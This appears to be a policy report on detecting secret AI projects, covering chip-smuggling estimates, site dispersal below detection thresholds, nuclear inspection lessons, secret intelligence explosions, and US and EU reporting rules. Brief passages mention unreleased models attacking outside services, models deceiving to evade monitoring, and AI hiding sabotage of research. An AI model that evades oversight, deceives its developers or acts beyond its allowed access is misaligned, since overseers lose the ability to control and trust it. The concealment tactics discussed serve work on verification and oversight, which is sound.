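How much power the project needs depends on its chips. Computing capacity equal to 500,000 H100s would draw 650 megawatts of IT power if built from H100s, but only about 220 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028. China could divide the 220-megawatt version among 25 sites of about 9 megawatts each, just below the size at which cooling equipment stands out. Dispersal would protect the program's capacity much better than the secret of its existence. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, investigators would have a 93% chance of finding at least one, though most of the others would probably stay hidden unless the first one led to them.

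### Whether a hidden program could keep pace

An undetected program would still have to compete with rivals that had far more chips, so it might not succeed.

In AI 2040, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go into AI research and development, 200 times as much compute as the hidden project has. The table shows how far behind hidden stocks of different sizes would be. The fourth column gives the number of years since the compute available for open research was as small as the hidden stock, assuming it had quadrupled every year. The last column gives the compute for a 100-day training run at 40% utilization.

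| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Open research compute, as a multiple | Years behind | Largest 100-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 | 3.8 | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 | 3.0 | 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 | 2.6 | 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

The comparison somewhat overstates the hidden project's lag, because the project could put all its chips into one effort while open developers divide theirs. If the largest open developer had a fifth of the research compute, it would have 40 times as much as the hidden project with 500,000 chips, and that project would be 2.7 years behind instead of 3.8.

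In an open race, the gap would also keep growing. A hidden program can't easily buy more chips without new risk of detection, so if the others continued to quadruple their compute each year, a 200-fold gap would become 800-fold after one year and 3,200-fold after two. Better algorithms would narrow the gap only if the program kept them to itself. A secret tenfold gain would reduce the original gap to 20-fold, which would still leave the program far behind.

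A treaty that slows everyone else changes this completely. Under Plan A, the open developers stop at a capability limit, and the hidden program can ignore it. By the scenario's own account, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the research compute of 2029 is a rough guide to what the hidden program needs to match. It can get there through efficiency alone:

years needed = log(200) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

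At a twofold gain each year, this takes 7.6 years. At threefold it takes 4.8, and at tenfold only 2.3.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. In the formula above, a decade corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year, much lower than most estimates of the recent rate. The AI Futures Project expects slow progress because Plan A restricts research on algorithms, which leak to covert programs. The plan still lets the world's compute grow, since chips don't leak. A small program would also make fewer discoveries and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, benefit less from methods that work best at large scale. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible, but only if the research restrictions are effective.

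Critics of the plan focus on this point. One commenter on AI 2040 expects researchers to find a fundamentally more efficient way for AI to learn, one that could run on modest hardware, and thinks the plan does too little to stop them. Another notes that if both governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. Kokotajlo replied to the first commenter that stricter limits on what researchers may tell one another would have benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

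Another commenter compared the hidden stock with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents match at least 1.5 million brains. The hardware therefore isn't obviously too small, but the program's researchers might not know what to run on it.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects to the plan's growing stock of monitored compute, which he calls "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, governments could quickly seize that compute and redirect it to the research the plan restricts. It is hard to reduce this danger without creating another, because a smaller monitored stock would make a hidden program relatively more powerful. If governments dismantled the chip industry, 100,000 hidden chips might be the most powerful AI cluster left.

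Time is partly a disadvantage for a hidden program, because its chips break. MIRI's researcher knows of no good estimate of how quickly this happens. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the program could not replace them, a stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 174,000 in ten years.

The gap is also smaller today than in the scenario. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have had about 0.6% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, more than twice the share of AI 2040's hidden project, though it would be only about a tenth the size of the largest known data center. A secret program that size probably wouldn't lead the world, but it could train a model close to the frontier.

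### What nuclear inspectors and spies missed

Nuclear history is the best evidence on whether rivals find and understand secret programs. According to the National Academies, US intelligence learned of every known foreign bomb program relatively early, well before the country had a device. Its estimates of dates and quantities were much less reliable. The four-year error about the Soviet bomb was the first example, and the table gives some later ones.

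| Program | What the United States learned early | What it missed or failed to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Identified the Lanzhou enrichment plant two years before the first test | Judged that the plant would not operate for another three years |
| Israel | Photographed the Dimona site during construction in the late 1950s | Inspectors never saw most of the key areas, and their visits ended in 1969 |
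| India | Identified the facilities behind the program years in advance | The 1974 test came as a surprise |
| Pakistan | Knew of the weapons effort by the mid-1970s | Cutting off aid in 1977 and 1979 did not stop it |
| South Africa | Suspected the program in the 1970s; a Soviet satellite found the test site | The country built six bombs in the 1980s |
| Iraq | Had considerable evidence of a buildup in the 1980s | The program was larger than analysts believed |

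Relying on "every known case" creates a selection problem, since nobody can count programs that remain unknown. The problem is less serious here than for leaks, because most successful bomb programs eventually tested a weapon. South Africa never did, but outsiders suspected its program anyway. An AI program has no equivalent of a test, so a similar list for AI could omit successful programs as well as abandoned ones.

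Inspectors can miss a secret program if they look only where a government tells them to, as happened in Iraq. Mauricio Baker's 2023 review of nuclear arms control and its lessons for AI treaties discusses undeclared sites that early safeguards missed. Until the 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked that nuclear material at declared sites was still there. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted these inspections while building its secret program elsewhere. The full extent of the program came out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much broader powers. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in countries that accept it.

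Baker nevertheless concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking an AI treaty would fall to levels that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and building an incomplete inspection system early so that governments can quickly close the gaps later. By December 2026 no such system existed for AI, so nuclear inspectors' later successes are weak evidence about the chance of finding a secret AI program now.

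Analysts can also wrongly conclude that a secret program exists. In 2002 US intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but investigators found after the invasion that it was not. Because Iraq had hidden things before, analysts had treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding. If they applied the same reasoning to AI, no country could prove that it had no secret data center.

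Even full cooperation leaves some doubt. South Africa dismantled its bombs, gave the IAEA a history of the program, opened its sites and let inspectors interview former staff. The inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output from its old records. They found nothing missing, but their figures were uncertain by up to 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

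### Hidden stocks and hidden production

The National Academies judged it very unlikely that a complete secret program to produce bomb material could escape discovery over time, because it needs mines, plants and at least several hundred people. But they concluded that a stock of existing material could stay hidden for years or perhaps decades. A building the size of a house can hold enough for hundreds of weapons, and the material needs little or no maintenance.

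AI chips are harder to detect before they are turned on, much as a stockpile is harder to detect than a production plant. A government could leave 100,000 chips in warehouses, where they would use no power and give off no heat. It could build the data center halls and substations openly, as an ordinary commercial project. If it then moved the chips in and began training, analysts might have only weeks or months to notice. The stored chips would lose value as newer ones came out, so stockpiling makes more sense as preparation for a treaty or a crisis than as a way to win an open race.

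Accounting can reveal a missing stock, but only a large one. The National Academies work through an example in which a country has 100 tons of material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons either way. If the country hid 2 tons, inspectors would have about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant discrepancy. If it hid only 0.4 tons, a fifth of the uncertainty, it would have a 94% chance of passing.

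Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China extends roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents above and below its midpoint. By the same rule of thumb, China could hide about 130,000 with little risk that chip accounting alone would reveal them. Other evidence, such as an informant or a power line, would raise the risk of detection. But the calculation suggests that outsiders can't yet use chip counts to rule out a Chinese program of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

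### Finding out in time to act

Governments have often known about a secret program and failed to stop it. The United States understood the purpose of Dimona and the Pakistani enrichment plant early enough to act, but other interests limited how far it would go. Diplomacy worked better in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden, where the United States learned of the weapons programs early enough to press political leaders, and all three countries gave the programs up. Some of those leaders may not have known everything their own scientists and soldiers were doing.

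All these programs took years, so there was time for several rounds of argument. An AI program could take much less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 2.8 hours and complete a run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 40 days. The draft agreement gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is quick for diplomacy and could be fast enough to interrupt a long run, but not to prevent a violation.

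A treaty therefore has to treat undeclared chips as the violation, without waiting to see what their owner does with them. The draft does this for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. According to the draft, if governments also destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. This would provide much more warning, but it would also be far more expensive.

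Even without a treaty, warning time could shrink to weeks if a known data center switched to secret work. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, since it can fail even when the other three hold.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to discourage an AI race without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Ideally, the threat of sabotage deters every state from trying.

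The proposal requires rivals to see one another's progress. A state has to know that a project exists, where to attack it, and whether it is close enough to success to justify the attack. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that the proposal understates how hard this is to learn.

The surprise over DeepSeek supports his view, as does the fact that companies have kept new models internal for weeks or months. A rival that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but attacking on weak evidence might mean bombing a company that only makes chatbots.

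Defenders of the proposal can reply that a rival doesn't need to measure progress precisely. It could threaten any very large data center whose owner refuses to explain what the facility is doing. MIRI's researcher similarly expects frightened governments enforcing a treaty to demand proof of innocence and destroy the infrastructure of those who can't provide it. The owner would then bear the burden of proof, and South Africa's experience suggests that even an honest owner could have trouble meeting it.

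A bigger problem is that the threat applies mainly to sites rivals can see. A state that expects attacks on its visible data centers has a new reason to build hidden ones. Hiding them would make its program slower and smaller, which might satisfy its rivals, but would also leave those rivals less certain about what the program had achieved.

Fear of punishment can still deter a hidden program, even if nobody can sabotage it. Suppose a leader would gain G from succeeding in secret and lose L if caught, and that the chance of being caught is p. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if:

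(1 − p) × G > p × L

Success has to be worth more than 2.3 times the loss when p is 70%, but only more than 0.43 times the loss when p is 30%. Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of p, so an agency that keeps its methods completely secret may catch more cheats but deter fewer. The formula also explains why people disagree about whether states would cheat at all. A leader who thinks superintelligence would win every future war may accept almost any risk, while one who thinks it would kill everybody has nothing to gain from building it.

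### Peacetime, a treaty and a crisis

In peacetime, a secret AI program usually doesn't break any international rules. Outsiders can watch from space, read trade records and recruit spies, but they can't demand to see inside a building. An unexplained data center proves very little. The hidden program also has to compete with rivals who are working at full speed, so it is less likely to be decisive even if it stays secret.

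A good treaty would make evidence much easier to interpret. The National Academies note that if a state has agreed to declare all its weapons, a single undeclared one is a violation unless the state can promptly explain it. An undeclared cluster of AI chips would likewise be a violation, so analysts would no longer need to prove what the chips were for. Inspectors could follow up a suspicious power line within days. But the treaty would also make a small hidden stock of chips more valuable, because it would hold back the program's competitors. A government that expected a treaty would therefore have a reason to hide chips before signing.

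Refusing an inspection would also be more incriminating under a treaty. The National Academies expect other countries to treat a refusal as an admission of guilt once somebody has presented a serious case against the country refusing.

A crisis may be the most dangerous of the three conditions. Inspectors may have to leave, and governments may close their airspace and guard their communications more carefully. A government could also take over known commercial data centers. It would need no new building or power line, so satellites might show nothing unusual even though the most important thing, the purpose of the work, had changed. Leaders would also be more willing to act on weak evidence, which would help if the program were real but could otherwise start a war.

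| | Peacetime without a treaty | Treaty in force | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access for outsiders | Satellites, trade records, spies | The same, with declarations and inspections | Satellites and spies, with less access on the ground |
| What an unexplained cluster proves | Little | A violation, unless the owner can explain it | Little, but leaders may assume the worst |
| Likely form of a secret program | A new site or secret work at a known one | Chips hidden before the treaty began | Seized commercial data centers |
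| Chance of keeping pace if hidden | Low | Higher, because others have slowed down | Depends on how much the state can seize |

### The United States and China as observers

American analysts have good information about the chips that foreign companies sell to China because the main suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, and Washington can ask them for records. Outside groups can also find some purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organization that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 300 H100s at the price Berg and Ho use. C4ADS also found that most of the buyers it examined had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Analysts can use such records to learn who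 wants chips, but the records cover a tiny part of the estimated total.

The United States knows less about the chips China makes itself than about the chips it imports. It can't fly over Chinese sites or count on Chinese utilities, newspapers and courts for information. China also restricts travel by its leading researchers, which makes it harder to meet potential informants abroad. As China's own chip production grows, American estimates based on trade will become less useful, and satellites and human sources will matter more.

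China can find American data centers more easily than the United States can find Chinese ones, because companies and local governments publish so much about them. But a secret US government program could hide among these known sites, because 100,000 chips are a much smaller share of American compute than of China's. The government could rent part of a commercial data center, and the building would look no different from above.

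Learning what American models can do depends more on espionage than on satellites. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, criticized the leading American laboratories for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" and leaving their models and methods exposed to Chinese theft. Some laboratories have tightened their security since then. If the essay was even partly right, China may have had better information about American laboratories' achievements than satellites could provide. It would have had much less access to a classified program with carefully chosen staff.

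The United States can better estimate how many foreign chips China has bought, while China can more easily find out where American data centers are. Neither can be confident that it knows what the other's best unreleased model can do.

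## Whether a company could escape warning

A frontier AI company can't hide that it exists. Its largest data centers are on public maps, and investors and reporters follow its spending. But it could hide how good its best model has become. The most important thing it could hide is a sudden jump in capability, especially one caused by AI that speeds up its own development.

### The case for a secret jump

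*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes how an AI company might set off an intelligence explosion in secret. Its author expects AI companies to automate their research and set off an intelligence explosion within a few years, and calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The argument rests on three claims: progress could be fast, the company would only need to use its AI internally, and it would benefit from secrecy.

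Progress could be fast because many copies of an automated researcher can work in parallel, day and night. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, explain why the acceleration might also be sudden. A single step that still needs people can hold up all the others. If AI did its part of the work in no time at all:

maximum speedup = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

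Raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% would raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. The real gain would be smaller, because experiments take computing time no matter who designs them. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. A very fast jump is plausible, but nobody has observed one yet.

The claim about internal use is stronger, since a model can do research without having any customers. The main doubt is whether developers need customers' interactions to train better models. They don't need them for tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming, and training on such tasks has driven a lot of recent progress. But IFP notes that these gains may not carry over to messier work, where customers' interactions could matter more.

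The author gives several reasons why a company might benefit from secrecy. News of a jump in capability could make competitors try harder and encourage foreign governments to steal the model. The company's own government might shut the project down, take it over or want to keep it secret for military advantage. Until now, other motives have favored openness. Founders enjoy releasing products, fame helps with hiring, and investors want to see users and revenue. The author expects hiring to matter less once AI can do more of the work.

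One commenter replied that the evidence so far points away from secrecy, and that competition reduces the value of a lead because cheap models can do much of what the best ones do. The releases of 2026 mostly support this. But the author answers that outsiders could be surprised even if nobody tried to hide anything, because if companies kept releasing models at the usual pace while research accelerated, each release would be a bigger jump than the last.

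### Money, customers, staff, spies and chips

The essay's estimates of the cost of an intelligence explosion run from $70 million to $2 trillion, a range too wide to be of much use. In its main scenario, the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, including the $54 billion Gorgon natural gas project, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company with $40 billion in the bank that lost $2 billion a month could continue for 20 months before it needed more. After that, it would have to give investors a reason to keep paying. It could tell a few of them about the program in confidence, but then more people would know the secret.

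Customers impose a similar limit. A company can sell its existing models for a few months without losing much business, but over several years it needs competitive products. If it sold weaker models trained with the help of the secret one, outsiders might notice that these models were unusually good for their price.

The essay answers the worry about staff mainly by arguing that AI workers would replace many of the people who might talk. An AI system can't quit or meet a reporter, and its owner can read everything it writes. A few senior researchers might direct thousands of AI workers. At the higher of Grimes's two leak rates, and without his formula's cap of one leak a year, a secret known to 5,000 people has about a 46% chance of getting out within six months, compared with 6% for one known to 500.

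AI workers also make secrecy harder for a company in one way. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than people's. An employee or investigator who obtained those logs would have much better evidence than someone who had overheard a conversation.

People may not believe a true warning without good evidence. The author expects that many readers would dismiss it as hype if a researcher announced online that an intelligence explosion had begun. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need logs, research results or a lot of internal correspondence. The author agreed that credible warnings were somewhat more likely than the essay had implied.

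Foreign spies might learn of a jump before the public did, but they would tell their own government. A rival state would then have warning while the company's own regulators might have none.

Outsiders who track the growth of a company's computing capacity could still miss a short jump. The author notes that most of the construction would happen before the jump, and that data centers running AI researchers look like those serving customers. Outsiders could in principle add up a company's chips and notice that many were not serving customers, but that is already normal, since research took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

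| Obstacle to secrecy | Jump within a few months | Jump over several years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | Weak: the company can spend money it already has | Strong: investors need reasons to keep paying |
| Customers | Weak: existing products still sell | Moderate: the company can sell weaker models |
| Staff | Moderate if thousands know, weak if dozens do | Strong if thousands know, moderate if dozens do |
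| Foreign spies | Moderate, but they warn only their own government | Strong, with the same limit |
| Computing capacity | Weak: existing sites may be enough | Moderate: new sites reveal growth but not its purpose |

None of these obstacles would reliably expose a jump in capability that took only a few months. Over several years, the need for money and the number of people involved would probably reveal that the company was holding something back, though perhaps not how capable the hidden system was.

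### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the main American law in force that covers internal models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization would cross that compute threshold in about 29 days.

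These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of those internal risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

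New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions, but its final text gives companies less time to report incidents and requires large developers to register with the state (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

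The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies may show compliance in other ways. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the international law firm BCLP, gives the deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents.

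| Rules | Who receives reports | How soon | What the public sees | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The safety framework, and anonymized annual incident reports from 2027 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
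| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The safety framework, a list of registered developers, and anonymized annual incident reports from 2028 | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code | The European Commission's AI Office | Safety framework within five business days of the company confirming it; a detailed report before a model goes on sale; critical infrastructure disruptions within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five | Little of what the office receives, because EU confidentiality rules apply | Yes, for companies that sign; Commission enforcement of the underlying rules began on August 2, 2026 |

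The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made more information public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, so the fine alone would hardly discourage a company that expected to gain billions from secrecy.

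The reports could also arrive too late. If the length of tasks that AI can complete began to double every month, it would grow eightfold between quarterly summaries. The summaries cover risks, so a company could report that its safeguards were adequate without explaining how much its research had accelerated. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators receive no underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summaries. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that should prompt a company to review its safeguards.

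Incident reports have a different weakness. Under both state laws, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. IFP concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models attacked outside services.

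SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A company working on a secret government project might therefore not have to report it to California.

The EU code comes closest to requiring early warning. A company that signs it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company sends this estimate to the AI Office as part of its safety framework, which must take into account models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. But companies define the risk levels themselves, and they need to review the framework only once a year unless something important seems to have changed.

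It is also unclear how far EU law covers a model that never goes on sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines arguments on both sides, including one based on an exception for scientific research. Even if the law covers such a model, the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market, so the AI Office might know the company's general procedures but not what its best internal model can do.

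### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 prohibits companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or managers with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment without the report.

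SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had begun doing most of the company's research might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but rapid progress isn't a violation in itself. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections, and the law doesn't specifically protect employees who go to the press.

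The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. IFP supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 that would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to public safety.

Whistleblower protection helps most when an employee has evidence and can take it to someone competent to judge it. An official who could demand the company's logs might confirm within days a claim that the public would dismiss as a rumor.

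### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can obtain documents that companies never planned to publish. It began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on the investigation on September 30, amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public. The agency confirmed on October 15 that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

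Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands. It wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. That same day, Anthropic was pitching a share sale to investors. The company has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

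Sworn testimony and internal documents could give the government a much better picture than a company's own summary. But the FTC's authority concerns unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, and a company can make rapid progress without harming or deceiving them. The subpoenas also came about three months after OpenAI's July incident, long enough for a short jump to be over. The investigation is therefore more useful for checking whether companies told the truth about past incidents than for warning of a new capability.

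### Measuring automated research

IFP recommends that companies publish much more about their use of AI in research. Its list has five categories:

1. general AI capabilities and the science behind them
2. how well AI performs research tasks
3. how the company uses AI in its own research
4. risk management and incidents
5. the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave

The third category would give outsiders the most warning. It includes the difference in performance between internal and public models, how often people review AI's work, and how the company divides its compute. IFP says the law requires hardly any public disclosure in the first three categories. IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily and would reserve legal mandates mainly for risk management. But a company trying to hide a jump would be the least likely to publish voluntarily.

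*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start by estimating two of them, the number of researchers and the division of compute, from public sources. The table covers several indicators from the two proposals.

| Indicator | Can outsiders check it without the company's help? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of researchers | Mostly, from professional profiles and hiring | May stay high until AI can do the last tasks that need people |
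| Division of compute between research and customers | Roughly, from published spending | Doesn't show how much internal AI workers use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Only if the company publishes detailed accounts | Also rises when chips cost more or training runs grow |
| Compute needed to reach a given test score | Partly, for released models | Says nothing directly about internal models |
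| Performance on research tasks | Yes, for released models | Tests are simpler than real research |
| Performance gap between internal and public models | No | Depends on the company's own tests |
| Share of research that AI completes | No | Companies may count the work differently |
| Attempts by AI to undermine the company's research | No, unless outsiders are affected | AI systems may hide them from the company too |

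A sudden improvement in released models may be the best public clue. If a company's cheap models began to improve much faster than its rivals', outsiders would have reason to ask whether a stronger internal model was helping to build them. A good new training method could also cause that improvement, and a company that released nothing would not leave this clue.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures show only automation that has already happened, and that companies might understate their automation to avoid government intervention. Progress could also speed up dramatically when AI takes over the last task that needs people, even if the measures barely move. Outside checks and common definitions would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes standard reports on the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete.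 These reports would use methods that protect confidential information.

Congress could make some of this reporting compulsory. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would go further and require reports on internal models shown to be capable of materially accelerating or automating AI research. It is the only one of these measures aimed directly at a secret jump, but it would still depend on the company to recognize and report what its model could do.

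IFP also proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's hub for AI testing, inside the leading companies. US nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants. Government specialists working alongside a company's researchers could notice a change in the pace of research within days, without waiting for the company to decide it was worth reporting.
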